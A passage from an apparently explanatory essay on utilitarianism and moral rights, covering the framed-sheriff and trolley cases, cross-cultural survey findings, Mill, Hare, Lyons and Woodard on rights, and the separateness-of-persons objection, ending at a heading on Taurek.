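Sprigge (1965), in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, defended utilitarianism by arguing that the examples are "fanciful" and that this takes away much of their force. In a real town the sheriff would need forged evidence and probably an accomplice, either of which could expose him, and the real murderer would still be free. If the truth came out, people would stop trusting the courts, and Smart agreed that the effects could be even worse than hundreds of painful deaths. So in practice a utilitarian will nearly always tell the sheriff not to frame the innocent man.

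If a utilitarian objects that someone might talk, critics can change the story so that the accomplice is dead. The case only has to be possible for the argument to work. Smart conceded that McCloskey could always strengthen the case until a utilitarian had to admit that the sheriff ought to frame the man.

Sprigge can grant this and still say that people's reactions to very strange situations are a poor guide to what is right. He also pointed out that utilitarianism could not criticise ordinary morality if it never disagreed with it. This is a good point, because a theory that agreed with every common moral conviction of the eighteenth century would have approved of many practices that nobody now defends.

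But the hidden-camera case is realistic, because covert recording is cheap and its targets often never learn of it. Even where the facts do favour the utilitarian, the utilitarian explanation of why the act is wrong seems mistaken. If framing the man is wrong because people may lose confidence in the law, the objection weakens as discovery becomes less likely. This explanation also arguably leaves out the main thing wrong with hanging him, which is the wrong done to the man himself.

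### The reply that nobody could be sure enough

Utilitarians can also reply that, although such situations could arise, nobody could know that they were in one. The surgeon's operation saves a net four lives if all goes well. Suppose that news of it would frighten people away from hospitals, and that a thousand of them would die of treatable illnesses. Then the operation does more harm than good on average if the chance of discovery is greater than four in a thousand. Few surgeons could be that confident that an anaesthetist would keep the operation secret.

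People are also likely to be wrong when they think they have found an exception. Suppose that killing for the greater good really would be for the best on only one in a thousand of the occasions when someone considers it, and that people judge such cases correctly 95 per cent of the time, which is generous. Over a thousand occasions, they would probably recognise the one real exception, but they would also wrongly identify about fifty others. A person who feels certain that a killing is justified would then be right about one time in fifty. A utilitarian can therefore call the sheriff reckless even if his plan happens to work.

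This reply is good practical advice for sheriffs, but it does not fully answer the argument, because critics can suppose that the evidence is good. It also implies that better evidence should strengthen the case for framing the man. Suppose the sheriff has informers in the mob and knows almost exactly how many people it will kill. On the utilitarian account, he has a much stronger reason to frame the man than a sheriff who is only guessing. Yet to most people his act seems no more justified, at least until the numbers become enormous. Where less is at stake, as with the cameras, a small risk of discovery may not outweigh the benefit.

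### The reply that the intuition is a useful habit misfiring

A bolder utilitarian challenges the judgement that the sheriff acts wrongly. Killing innocent people nearly always does great harm, so it is useful for parents to bring up their children to recoil from it. People raised this way still recoil when a philosopher stipulates that a particular killing will do good. On this view, their horror at what the sheriff does comes from a habit suited to ordinary cases but not to this one, and it is not evidence about whether he acts wrongly.

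Smart was drawn to this idea and suggested that people should discount their anti-utilitarian feelings, as far as possible, as products of childhood conditioning. But he recognised that approval of utilitarianism may also be a product of conditioning, which weakens the argument.

Psychologists have since gathered much evidence about what prompts these verdicts, mostly from tram cases. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), the largest study of this kind when it appeared, analysed answers from 70,000 visitors to a website in ten languages, with at least 200 people from each country. Each visitor saw three pictures in random order and chose what "the man in blue" should do. On average across countries, 81 per cent said he should throw the switch in the ordinary case, 72 per cent said he should throw it when the track loops back,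 and 51 per cent said he should push a large man off a footbridge. Support for acting followed this same order across the three cases in all 42 countries.

Fewer respondents accepted the sacrifice in the footbridge case than in the ordinary switch case, which supports Foot and Thomson's view that people respond to more than the number of lives saved. But Thomson wrote that everybody she asked thought it wrong to push the man, whereas half of these respondents would have him pushed. The sample may partly explain this difference. Of the roughly 20,000 visitors who also answered questions about themselves, three-quarters were men, three-quarters were under 32 and 73 per cent had been to college. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that acceptance of such sacrifices has risen over recent decades, to between 45 and 60 per cent among people born after 1990.

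Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated a 2009 experiment on why people object to sacrificing someone in the footbridge case. According to the 2024 review *Beyond Trolleyology*, they tested people in 45 countries and found that respondents in every country favoured sacrifice more at the switch than on the footbridge. They also found that people in every cultural group they compared object more when the agent must use physical force on the victim. The original experiment had suggested that force matters especially when the victim's death is the means of saving the others, but their evidence for this was inconclusive in Eastern and Southern countries.

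The results vary more outside industrial societies. In a study included in the same review, indigenous people in the Yalimo valley in Papua were less in favour than Canadians of sacrificing one person to save several. But *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a 2021 study of a farming population in Nicaragua, found high acceptance of the utilitarian option. So the ranking of the cases may be very widespread, even though the level of approval varies.

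The finding about force is the most useful to a utilitarian. Whether someone kills with their hands or a lever seems to have no moral importance, so a verdict that depends on it looks unreliable. Joshua Greene, one of the psychologists who began this research, argues in Lillehammer's collection that such patterns in people's intuitions are unjustified when examined closely.

The argument needs a moral premise as well as a psychological one, because no experiment can establish that force is morally irrelevant. Thomson held that shoving a person infringes a right even if it does no harm. This does not support her view of every version of the case, because she thought it just as wrong to wobble the handrail so that the man falls. Anyone who would wobble the rail but not push is probably responding to a morally irrelevant difference.

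Even if pulling the lever and pushing the man are morally alike, it does not follow that pushing is right. Both acts could be permissible or both could be wrong, and Thomson eventually concluded that the bystander should not pull the lever either.

Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, gave 94 English participants four stories, set at a switch or on a footbridge, in which a train would either kill people or injure them badly without lasting effects. Participants were more willing to act at the switch, but whether the victims would die or recover made no detectable difference. This result would be expected if people follow a rule against pushing others into danger, however badly those others are hurt, but also if they act from a crude habit that ignores what is at stake. A utilitarian would not expect a difference either, because the trade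 is still one person for five.

The answers also depend on what researchers ask. Jiang and Harvey's participants rated how likely they were to carry out the sacrifice lower than how acceptable they thought other people would find it. Earlier studies, which asked people for their own moral opinion, found the opposite. In one, 51 per cent chose to act but only 43 per cent judged it acceptable. When Jiang and Harvey repeated the experiment in China, participants were less willing to throw the switch than the English participants had been, and the gap between what they would do and what they thought others would accept was wider.

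Social pressure may explain some of this. Awad and colleagues found that people approve of sacrifice more in countries where it is easy to form new relationships and leave old ones. The correlation was 0.67 for the switch case and 0.64 for the footbridge case. They suggest that endorsing sacrifice makes people seem less trustworthy, which does them more harm where friends are hard to replace. If so, some people's verdicts reflect a wish to be liked. But people may have good reason to distrust someone who would push a stranger off a bridge, since that person might be willing to sacrifice them too.

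Surveys of this kind are good evidence about what people think and fairly good evidence about what leads them to think it. They can correct philosophers who report that "everybody" agrees, and can weaken an argument like Foot's, which infers the principle behind people's verdicts from the pattern of those verdicts. The lecture notes *Foot and Trolley Cases* point out that she was guessing about what caused the verdicts, and quote a research review in which psychologists conclude that many moral and non-moral factors combine to produce them.

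But a majority cannot make an act right, so the 81 per cent who would throw the switch do not settle whether the bystander may. Nor does that figure establish what people believe about it, because the website offered only two choices and could not separate those who think that the man in blue must throw the switch, as a utilitarian does, from those who think only that he may. Guy Kahane and Jim Everett, also writing in Lillehammer's collection, warn that the answers psychologists call "utilitarian" often have little to do with utilitarianism and do not predict agreement with the rest of it. Most important, these studies used trams, so they provide some reason to distrust fine distinctions between switches and footbridges, but much less reason to distrust the judgement that a sheriff may not hang a man he knows to be innocent.

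Philosophers do not agree about all the cases either. In a reply printed directly after Foot's essay, Elizabeth Anscombe expressed "a curious disagreement" about the scarce drug. She saw nothing wrong in giving the whole supply to the one patient, because none of the five could say that the doctor owed it to them. Neither woman was confused about the facts or reacting to physical force, so no experiment would have settled the matter.

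### Accepting the conclusion

The remaining reply is to agree that the sheriff ought to frame the man. McCloskey wrote that Smart was the only contemporary utilitarian "happy" to say this. Smart objected mildly to the word, which he thought made him look like a very reprehensible person. He was unhappy with the conclusion but thought that a consistent utilitarian had to accept it.

Smart's reason was that the alternative is also very hard to accept. Anyone who forbids the sheriff to act has to say that hundreds of people should die painfully when he could have saved them. Smart thought that someone who cares about human welfare should find this at least as disturbing as one unjust execution. He hoped the choice would never arise, and noted that a utilitarian can consistently hope so, because injustice always causes misery and is at best the lesser of two evils.

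Smart added that most of us would probably dislike and fear anyone capable of framing the innocent man, even if framing him were right. Such toughness would be dangerous in someone also tempted to act selfishly. A utilitarian might therefore prefer to live among people too squeamish to do the right thing in extreme cases, and to be one of them. (From "untutored sociological observation", he thought utilitarians more trustworthy than most people.) Smart can thus explain why we recoil from the sheriff while still holding that the sheriff acts rightly. On this view, people should have a character that will sometimes lead them to act wrongly by utilitarian standards, an idea that some utilitarians have made central to their view.

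Whether Smart's position is reasonable depends on whether one should be readier to give up a general principle or a judgement about a particular case. Smart doubted that ethics works like science, where an observation usually counts against a theory and not the other way round. He thought that moral principles express attitudes, and saw no reason why a feeling about one sheriff should count for more than a general feeling of benevolence towards everybody. When he first defended utilitarianism, he responded to such conflicts with "so much the worse for the common moral consciousness". By 1973 he was less sure, and McCloskey's example had made him somewhat sympathetic to testing principles by cases. He suspected that no ethical system could satisfy all of a person's attitudes. He was not drawn to a compromise, because he could not see how anyone would balance a serious injustice against hundreds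 of painful deaths.

Smart's doubt about using cases as evidence does not clearly favour the utilitarian. The principle of always maximising welfare is attractive partly because it so often gives the right answer, as in cases about runaway trams and scarce drugs. Someone who uses these cases to support the principle cannot easily ignore the cases that count against it. Smart could say that he relies on benevolence alone, but benevolence is a reason to help the people whom the mob threatens, and it does not obviously include a willingness to hang someone else to save them.

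Williams, who wrote the other half of the book, found some of the features that Smart liked in utilitarianism "horrible". But he wanted readers to ask first, "do you really accept utilitarianism's way of looking at the question?", rather than simply consult their feelings about examples and count the results. A sheriff who lets the innocent man go because he calculates that the riot will kill too few people to justify an execution has reached the verdict that the critics wanted. But he still assumes that he would have been entitled to kill the man if the figures had been different, and many of the critics object to that assumption.

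## Utilitarian theories that include rights

For Smart, the only reason not to frame the sheriff's prisoner is the harm it would do. Other utilitarians think the prisoner has a right not to be framed, and that he has it because people are better off where such rights exist. Bentham, who founded the utilitarian movement in England, would have rejected this view as confused.

### Bentham on natural rights

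Bentham held that rights come from laws. In *Anarchical Fallacies*, his commentary on the declarations of rights of the French Revolution, he called the idea of natural rights that no government may abolish "nonsense upon stilts". According to Woodard's *Taking Utilitarianism Seriously* (2019), he thought talk of moral rights both confused and politically dangerous. It was confused because a good reason for wanting a right is not itself a right, just as hunger, he remarked, is not bread. It was dangerous because anybody who disliked a law, however useful, could claim a natural right to disobey it.

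Bentham replaced natural rights with legal ones, and he argued that a legislature should create, keep or repeal them according to their effect on the general happiness. On this view, a slave in a country that permits slavery has no right to be free, but the legislature has an excellent reason to give him that right.

This treatment works quite well for some claims about moral rights. Schmidtz, in *Moral Rights*, mentions a nineteenth-century woman who claimed a moral right to open a bank account in her own name, and one can take her to mean that the law ought to let her. But suppose a state imprisons a man without a fair trial, and its laws recognise no right to one. Woodard points out that most people think the state has already wronged him. Saying that the law should change leaves this out. So does saying that the detention was wrong, because an act can be wrong without wronging anyone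 in particular.

### Mill's account

Bentham's successor John Stuart Mill tried to give such thoughts a utilitarian foundation. In *Utilitarianism and human rights*, Gibbard (1984) writes that Bentham accepted that utilitarianism and the rights of man were incompatible, while Mill argued that a far-sighted utilitarianism supports strong rights to individual freedom and democratic participation. Mill developed his theory in stages in the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861).

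Mill first argued that to call an act wrong is to imply that the person who did it ought to be punished, whether by law, by other people's opinion or by their own conscience. A man who spends his evening watching football when he could have been visiting the sick does less good than he might. On this view, though, he has done nothing wrong unless he ought to be punished for it, even if only by a guilty conscience.

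Mill then separated justice from the rest of morality. An injustice is a wrong done to a particular person who can claim something "as a matter of right", such as an employee who is owed wages. A rich woman who never gives to charity may be acting wrongly, but no particular poor person can demand her money.

On Mill's account, a person has a right to something when they have a valid claim on society to protect their possession of it, by law or by education and public opinion. If society should leave the matter to luck or to the person's own efforts, the person has no right to it.

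As Brink notes, a Kantian could accept everything so far. Mill's account becomes specifically utilitarian when he argues that the general happiness determines which acts people ought to punish and which claims society ought to protect. He thought security especially important, since few things hurt people more than being let down by something they had always relied on.

The theory handles the case of the hidden cameras well. For Mill, whether the researchers violated a right of the old woman they secretly filmed depends on whether society does best to protect people against secret filming in their homes. It very probably does, and if so the researchers violated her right, even though they did more good than harm and she never knew about the filming.

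Brink, however, has objected that the theory explains rights by what society should punish, when people normally think that society should punish an act because it violates a right. Woodard is less troubled by this, since philosophical explanations sometimes reverse the order people expect. He thinks the theory's focus on punishment is a more serious fault, because respecting rights also includes taking them into account in decisions, relying on other people to do the same, and apologising for lapses.

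Mill's account also has difficulty with cases where protecting people would do more harm than good. Suppose a small religious sect is so unpopular that protecting its meetings would set off riots worse than anything its members would suffer from having to stop. If society does best to leave the members unprotected, then on Mill's account they have no right to meet. It seems more natural to think that they have a right to meet, even though enforcing it would do too much harm.

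### Rules, habits and exceptions

Rule utilitarians judge acts by rules, and judge the rules by their effects on welfare. Miller and Williams (not the Williams who wrote with Smart) report in *The Limits of Utilitarianism* (1982) that David Lyons, an American philosopher, read Mill as a rule utilitarian who also counted the welfare lost through punishing people against a rule. Richard Brandt defended a rule-utilitarian theory in which, roughly, people have the rights that the best rules for their society would give them.

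R. M. Hare kept the direct test of utility but distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, people imagine themselves in the position of everyone affected and give equal weight to equally strong preferences. They use this method to choose simple principles, including principles about rights, and to settle conflicts between them. In daily life they think at the intuitive level, where they follow the principles without recalculating. Hare's reply to J. L. Mackie appears in *Utility and Rights*, edited by Frey (1984).

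In Hare's example, Tom has a consuming desire for Ann, who refuses him because of only a slight preference. Her right to refuse protects the weaker preference against the stronger, so it can seem that a utilitarian should deny she has it. Hare answered that a critical thinker compares general principles, and that a principle giving everybody control of their own body serves people's interests far better than one that lets the stronger desire win. Equal concern for everyone's interests therefore leads to rules that favour one person over another in a particular case. Hare also thought that people should be extremely reluctant to override such rights, and should feel bad when they do.

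Gibbard explained why these rights should have few exceptions. In a passage reproduced in *Gibbard on Utilitarian Rights* (2006), he supposed that violating the commonly recognised human rights usually does more harm than good. There may be exceptions, but people will disagree about what they are, even after careful investigation. Even where they agree, an unqualified principle may appeal to them more strongly than one with conditions.

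An invented example roughly illustrates this. A health official who investigates outbreaks of food poisoning can read patients' medical records without their consent, and does so whenever she expects it to do more good than harm. She is right in one case out of ten, when she traces the outbreak to a batch of oysters, for a net gain of 5 units of welfare. In the other nine she learns nothing useful, and each invasion of privacy reduces welfare by 1 unit. Together, the ten breaches leave people 4 units worse off than if she had followed a firm rule never to read a record without consent.

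A utilitarian can therefore favour giving patients a right to confidentiality and training officials to respect it even when they feel sure that a breach would help. The official felt sure all ten times, so her confidence does not identify the one case in which a breach would help.

This result depends on how often she is mistaken. If she is correct with probability *p*, each breach produces an average of 5*p* − (1 − *p*) units, which is positive when *p* is greater than one in six. An official who was correct in two of ten breaches would gain 10 units and lose 8, so she would do better to trust her own judgement.

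A review panel might do better than the firm rule. It might allow the one useful breach and stop seven of the nine harmful ones, for a net gain of 3 units. But if patients who heard about the panel began to hide things from their doctors, and this did more than 3 units of harm, the firm rule would be best. To decide how strict a right should be, a utilitarian therefore needs to know a good deal about how people will react to it.

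### Lyons's objection

Suppose a laboratory result now shows the official that a particular patient's record will identify the contaminated food. He has refused consent. If she reads it, neither he nor anyone else will ever find out, and she won't become any more willing to read records in future. The rule is useful because it prevents nine mistakes, but she knows that reading this record would not be one of them.

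In Lyons's example, Mary rents a house with a driveway that only she may use. Late one night a neighbour parks there without asking, to save himself a long cold walk. He correctly expects to move the car before she needs to get out. Lyons argued that utilitarians can't explain why Mary's right to the driveway should matter to her. Mintoff reconstructs the argument from this example in *Can utilitarianism justify legal rights with moral force?*

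Lyons took utilitarianism to be the view that human welfare is the only sound basis for moral judgements about both institutions and acts. A system of private driveways may well promote welfare better than any alternative, and if so utilitarianism justifies Mary's legal right. But the best system will sometimes forbid acts that would do good. Mintoff suggests two reasons for this: lawmakers lack the resources to consider every possible situation, and rules meant to deter people must penalise their acts even when a particular penalty does no good. The neighbour's parking is one such forbidden act, and it does slightly more good than harm. Utilitarianism therefore justifies it too, and Mary's right makes no difference to whether he should park there.

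According to Lyons, a right should set up an "argumentative threshold", so that considerations that would otherwise justify interfering with someone are no longer enough. He did not think the threshold had to be very high. For example, an ambulance driver on an urgent call may block the driveway even if Mary objects.

Many who believe in rights would tell the health official to read the record if doing so would save people from serious illness, so the objection does not depend on thinking that she must leave it closed. The objection is that a utilitarian who judges each act by its results would have to tell her to read it even for a guaranteed net benefit of a hundredth of a unit, as if the patient had no right to confidentiality.

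Lyons also discussed officials who must decide whether to enforce a right against other people, such as a policeman whom Mary asks to have the car towed. Flathman (1984), in *Moderating Rights*, distinguishes this from the case of an official who would violate the right herself. Police officers may have some discretion about enforcement, and an officer who declines to tow the car does not always exceed his authority, but the health official cannot appeal to this discretion to justify her action.

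### Rule worship and collapse

A rule utilitarian can reply that Lyons was attacking a different theory. Lyons assumed that welfare justifies acts directly, whereas rule utilitarians think that an act is wrong if the best rules forbid it. The best rules forbid reading the record, so the official may not read it.

Smart called this attitude rule worship. If the rule exists only to make people better off, it seems irrational to follow it when one knows for certain that breaking it will make them better off.

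The rule utilitarian might respond by changing the rule to forbid reading records without consent "unless a laboratory result proves that it will help". The new rule seems to do more good than the old one, but the same argument supports an exception for each further useful breach. Once the rule allows every breach that would do good, following it leads to the same decisions as judging case by case. Frey recalls that new versions of rule utilitarianism multiplied in the 1960s and 1970s, and that critics then made this charge of "collapse", which helped end their brief dominance.

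The collapse is avoidable, because the argument for it depends on people following each rule perfectly, and rules have to work for people who make mistakes. Officials told to make an exception whenever they are certain would probably make it in all ten cases, since they would feel certain each time. Patients would also know that the exceptions existed. If one counts the effort of teaching a rule, the harm done by misapplying it and the anxiety it causes, the best rule is likely to be fairly simple, with few exceptions.

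However, this reply does not answer the charge of rule worship. It explains why a legislator should not write the exception into the rule, but not why the official should follow the rule when she already knows that her case is exceptional.

### Hare and Brandt

Hare would have told her to distrust such certainty, which is sensible advice and may be all that an official needs in practice. But if she really does know, critical thinking favours reading the record, and the principle she learnt gives her no further reason against it. Woodard makes a similar criticism of all theories that explain rights as useful habits of decision. These theories explain why officials should be disposed to respect confidentiality, but not why breaching it would wrong the patient.

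In *Utilitarianism and Moral Rights* (1984), Brandt argued that there is no real logical difficulty in combining utilitarianism with moral rights. But in *Comments on Professor Card's Critique*, he explained that he had defended utilitarianism in general against Lyons's objection, and that Hare's version did seem open to it. If Brandt was right, it matters a great deal whether utilitarians apply the test of utility to the act itself or only to rules.

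Mintoff draws on the theory of intentions, where a similar puzzle arises about self-interest. A resolution can be worth making even though some of the acts it requires are not in a person's interest when the time comes. A recent answer is that the benefits of the resolution justify making it, and that having made it can then justify carrying it out. Mintoff suggests that commitments might justify respecting Mary's right in the same way. The idea is promising for an official who has sworn to keep records confidential. It is less clear what it implies for the neighbour, because Mary's right is supposed to bind him too, but he has probably never made any resolution about driveways.

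### Woodard's reply

Woodard's own theory is the most developed recent attempt to answer Lyons. He thinks people have two kinds of reason for acting. An *act-based* reason comes from the good an act would do, and a *pattern-based* reason comes from the good done by a larger pattern of behaviour that the act would be part of. For example, a citizen may have a pattern-based reason to vote even if her vote will change nothing.

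On Woodard's theory, moral rights consist largely of pattern-based reasons. In many places people generally do not torture one another or stop one another from speaking, and they treat the fact that something would be torture as normally enough to rule it out. This pattern makes everyone's life more secure, leaves people free to find out what is good for them, and lets everybody know who has the authority to decide what. Each person therefore has a reason to play their part in it. Woodard describes the pattern only in terms of behaviour and motives, so the explanation does not assume that rights already exist.

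The health official then has an act-based reason to read the record and a pattern-based reason to leave it closed. Woodard thinks the reasons that make up rights usually, but not always, outweigh the reasons against them, which would give the patient's right roughly the threshold that Lyons wanted. Lyons had argued that a utilitarian must admit some reason to break the best rules when breaking them would do good, and concluded that the rules have no moral force. Woodard replies that this does not follow, because the reason to keep a rule can be stronger than the reason to break it.

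He can also explain why Mary's legal right matters morally. In his example, someone agrees to mend a gate in return for borrowing a neighbour's wheelbarrow. Once the gate is mended, the borrower has a moral right to use the wheelbarrow, even if the law's distribution of property is not perfectly just. People need to be able to rely on one another, and often they can do so only by treating a reasonably just legal system as authoritative, whether the property is a wheelbarrow or a driveway.

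One objection is that the official should play her part in a slightly better pattern than uniform respect, one that includes the useful breaches. Woodard answers that most of the benefits come from people's motives. Patients feel secure because officials are strongly disposed not to pry, and a disposition that strong will also stop officials from prying on the rare occasions when it would help. Officials therefore cannot add the useful breaches and still keep the motive that makes patients feel secure.

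This works well against a general policy of making exceptions, but less well against a single secret breach. If every other official keeps the usual motives and this one reads one record, patients are just as secure as before and fewer people fall ill. To explain why she still has a reason to follow the ordinary pattern, Woodard has to say which patterns give people reasons. He suggests that established practices and some other patterns do, but admits that he has no complete account. He also concedes that with only the weakest conditions on which patterns count, pattern-based reasons would never conflict with act-based ones. So his answer to Lyons depends on an unfinished part of his theory. He shows how utility might give rise to a reason to act against utility in a particular case, which Hare could not do, but he has not yet established that such reasons exist.

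### The kind of right a utilitarian can affirm

Rule utilitarians usually derive rights from the best possible rules, whereas Woodard derives them from patterns of respect that already exist. He therefore avoids asking people to follow ideal rules alone when this would achieve nothing. If a lake would recover only if all the fishermen stayed ashore on Sundays, and none of the others will, one man who stays ashore loses a day's catch without helping the lake.

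A drawback of Woodard's theory is that it makes rights depend on what other people do. He accepts that moral rights have not always existed, but points out that the people who respect a right need not live under the same government. A prisoner in a state that permits torture, for example, still has a right against it, because plenty of people there and abroad refuse to torture anyone. But in the case of an ancient society where practically nobody saw anything wrong with slavery, his theory seems to imply that slaves had no moral right to be free, although their suffering was always a strong reason to free them. Brandt's kind of theory does better here, since the best rules for that society would presumably have forbidden slavery whatever its members believed.

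Either theory can support something recognisable as a right. The patient's right to confidentiality gives the official a duty that still holds when she expects a small gain from breaking it. Only he can release her from the duty, by consenting. This partly explains why a breach would wrong him in particular, and not just reduce total welfare. In Brink's terms the right is contributory, so a large enough gain can still outweigh it.

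A utilitarian cannot affirm a right that would hold whatever the facts were about what makes people better off. Suppose a society did best, after counting all the fear and resentment, by protecting everyone's medical records except those of a small and friendless minority. A utilitarian can plausibly say that no actual society is like this. But if one were, the best rules would exclude the minority, and so would the most beneficial pattern of respect. The minority would have no right to confidentiality, so confidentiality would not be a human right.

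## The objection that persons are separate, and the question of adding up benefits

A utilitarian who would leave a friendless minority without a right to confidentiality reasons that everyone else gains more than the minority loses. The American philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick disagreed about much of politics, but both thought that such reasoning could not justify the loss. Rawls held in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that each person has "an inviolability founded on justice", which even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override. Nozick held in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that sacrificing someone for the good of society is really using one person to benefit others.

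### The argument from separate lives

Rawls and Nozick both relied on a contrast between one life and many. In an example from the introductory series Essential Scholars (2022), a student skips a party to study for an important exam. She loses an evening but gets the benefit herself. Nozick's point was that there is "no social entity with a good that undergoes some sacrifice" in the way she does. One can set out the argument like this:

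1. A person can reasonably accept a loss now for a greater gain later.
2. This is reasonable because the person who bears the loss also gets the gain.
3. A society is not a person, so when one member loses and others gain, nobody both bears the loss and gets the gain.
4. So the gains to others do not compensate the loser.
5. So the greater size of those gains does not, by itself, justify imposing the loss.

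Suppose a doctor offers the healthy traveller a treatment that requires three weeks in hospital but will add ten weeks to her life. She would do well to accept. If the health authority instead locks her up for three weeks to add ten weeks to a stranger's life, the figures are the same, but she loses three weeks and gains nothing. Rawls thought that utilitarians miss this difference because they balance gains and losses across a whole society the way one person balances them within her own life.

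Few utilitarians would dispute the first four steps, but the fourth applies to both sides. If the authority releases the travellers, a hundred residents die and nobody compensates them either. Richard Chappell (2025), in *Separate people have independent value*, grants that trade-offs between people differ from trade-offs within a life, but he thinks the extra reasons apply equally to both sides and cancel out. So a defender of the argument has to explain why the travellers' uncompensated loss matters more than the residents'.

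Nozick could appeal to what people already have a right to. The young man in the surgeon's consulting room owns his organs, so taking them imposes a loss on him, whereas leaving him alone only fails to benefit the five patients. This gives a reason to favour the young man, but it assumes that he has a right to his organs. The separateness of persons helps to explain why overriding that right for a larger total benefit would be wrong, but it does not establish that he has the right.

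The other way to break the tie is to compare people's losses one at a time and spare whoever would lose most. This needs no assumption about rights, but it does not protect them very well. Suppose one patient will die without a new kidney and a healthy man refuses to give one of his. The patient would lose his life and the healthy man would lose a kidney, so the comparison favours taking the kidney by force, even though no benefits have been added up. Similarly, the old woman with hidden cameras in her flat suffers no noticeable harm, so preventing even one broken hip would justify filming her.

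Whether to accept rights is therefore a separate question from whether to add up people's interests, as Patrick Wu also observes in *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*. A person could believe in rights and also add up interests, allowing a large enough total to override a right. A person could also reject both and hold that society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible.

### Fair shares and the value of each person

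Perhaps the argument supports a fairer distribution instead. In *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, Brink (1993) defends a version of utilitarianism that gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, which he thinks is compatible with the separateness of persons. For example, if benefits to the badly off count double, ten units of benefit for a poor woman matter more than fifteen for a rich one. In *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, Brink (2020) later argued that the separateness of persons raises but does not answer the question of when to add up benefits.

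This seems right about the argument as it stands. People can agree that a loss needs a justification that takes the person who bears it seriously, and still disagree about whether giving her loss extra weight is enough. Extra weight would not protect her if enough other people stood to benefit. If her loss counted for a hundred times its size, it would take a hundred times as many beneficiaries to outweigh it.

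Norcross (2008), in *Two Dogmas of Deontology*, complained that critics of consequentialism often charge it with ignoring the separateness of persons but rarely explain the charge, and argue for it even less. He divided it into two objections, one to adding up what is good for different people and the other to letting such sums decide what anyone ought to do. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the separateness of persons*, examined several interpretations of the charge and concluded that none gives a reason to reject aggregation, or combining different people's claims.

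A critic can reply to Norcross by keeping only the second objection, agreeing that five deaths are worse than one but denying that this permits the surgeon to kill. The reply is consistent, but it no longer gets much support from the premise that people lead separate lives. It depends mostly on the claim that there is something specially wrong with killing the young man.

Chappell imagines Amy, who wants each person to flourish, and Jim, who wants only that the worst-off person should be less badly off. Jim stops caring about someone's suffering as soon as he finds somebody worse off. Amy has a separate wish for every person, so five deaths frustrate five of her wishes. Chappell thinks that Amy respects people as separate and Jim does not, even though her concerns add up. He contrasts her with a cruder utilitarian who cares only about the total and would swap one person for another as readily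 as a twenty-dollar note for two tens.

This is a good defence against the charge that utilitarians must regard people as interchangeable. It also counts heavily against Jim, although few opponents of utilitarianism are as narrow as he is. But it doesn't answer the traveller, who never complained that the officials failed to care about her. They may care a great deal, and apologise, while still locking her in, just as Amy would grieve for the young man and still help the surgeon.

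### Choosing without knowing one's place

Another argument for adding up benefits is based on what people would choose if they did not know who they were going to be. Behind this "veil of ignorance", as Rawls called it, the young man and the five patients would each be equally likely to be any of the six. Each would have a one in six chance of survival if the surgeon did nothing, since only the healthy man would live, and a five in six chance if the surgeon operated, so anyone who wanted to live would choose the operation.

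The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning in the 1950s to defend utilitarianism. If someone has an equal chance of being any of *n* people, whose welfare levels are *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, their expected welfare is (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) ÷ *n*, which is the average. Harsanyi thought a rational chooser would pick the arrangement with the highest expected welfare. When the number of people is fixed, the arrangement with the highest average also has the highest total.

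Rawls used a veil to reach a very different conclusion. The people behind his veil do not know the odds of ending up in any particular place. They choose principles for the basic structure of society rather than voting on single acts, and these principles will regulate everything they agree on later. They must choose principles they could keep even if they turned out to be among the losers.

Suppose one arrangement gives nine people 100 units of welfare each and a tenth person 10, while another gives all ten people 80. Harsanyi's chooser prefers the first because its average is higher, at 91 rather than 80. Rawls's people prefer the second because they worry about being the tenth person. Harsanyi objected that such caution would be absurd in ordinary life. Under such a rule, someone in New York would have to turn down an excellent job in Chicago and take a miserable one at home, because the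 plane might crash. Rawls answered that he recommended the cautious rule only for unusual choices, in which people cannot estimate the odds and the worst outcomes are intolerable.

Caution alone does not save the young man, however. Someone dies whether or not the surgeon operates, so the worst position is equally bad under both policies. If the cautious chooser breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst positions, they will favour the operation, because it lets the second-worst-off person survive. Rawls's theory protects the young man because people first choose a set of basic liberties for the whole society, which surgeons must then respect.

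*Savulescu's Epidemic* (Chappell, 2013) bears on whether the young man would have to accept a choice he would have made behind the veil. It discusses a case of Julian Savulescu's in which people really don't know beforehand how they will fare. A disease leaves its victims unconscious, and only one in six will recover. Doctors can find out which patients have the right antibodies and extract enough from one of them to save five others, but the extraction kills the donor. Before the epidemic, everybody would improve their chances by voting for a policy of extraction. Chappell thinks it would be special pleading for the one in six to refuse afterwards, since only luck distinguishes them from the rest.

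But nobody held the vote, and people are not bound by an agreement they would have made but did not. Dworkin said of Rawls's hypothetical contract that "it is no contract at all". For example, a woman who would have joined her colleagues' lottery syndicate if they had asked her does not owe them her share of the stake after they lose.

A commenter on Chappell's article suggested asking people in advance whether they wanted to take part. Doctors would treat those who joined and might kill them for their antibodies, but would leave everyone else alone. Chappell agreed that this was more comfortable, but said he would impose extraction on everyone if there was no time to ask, because refusing would be irrational. The commenter then supposed that there had been time to ask and that 90 per cent had refused. If it would be wrong to override those refusals, favourable odds alone cannot justify the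 killing. It would also be odd if officials gained more power over people by not asking them.

Chappell could compare this to emergency doctors treating unconscious patients on the assumption that they would agree. But those doctors expect to benefit the patient they are treating. Extracting the antibodies can only harm the patient, because the test has already shown that this patient will recover without help.

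The argument is more persuasive when the odds really were in people's favour and those who lost the bet lost little. Suppose everyone in the city of a million was equally likely to be among the thousand travellers on the plane. A quarantine policy gave each resident a one in a thousand chance of losing 21 days, an average loss of about half an hour, and added about a day and a half to each resident's life expectancy. The officials can truthfully tell the traveller that, before she flew, the policy was a good bet for her. They cannot say this to a foreigner who was only changing planes, and the surgeon cannot say it to a young man who has always been healthy.

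### Taurek's coin

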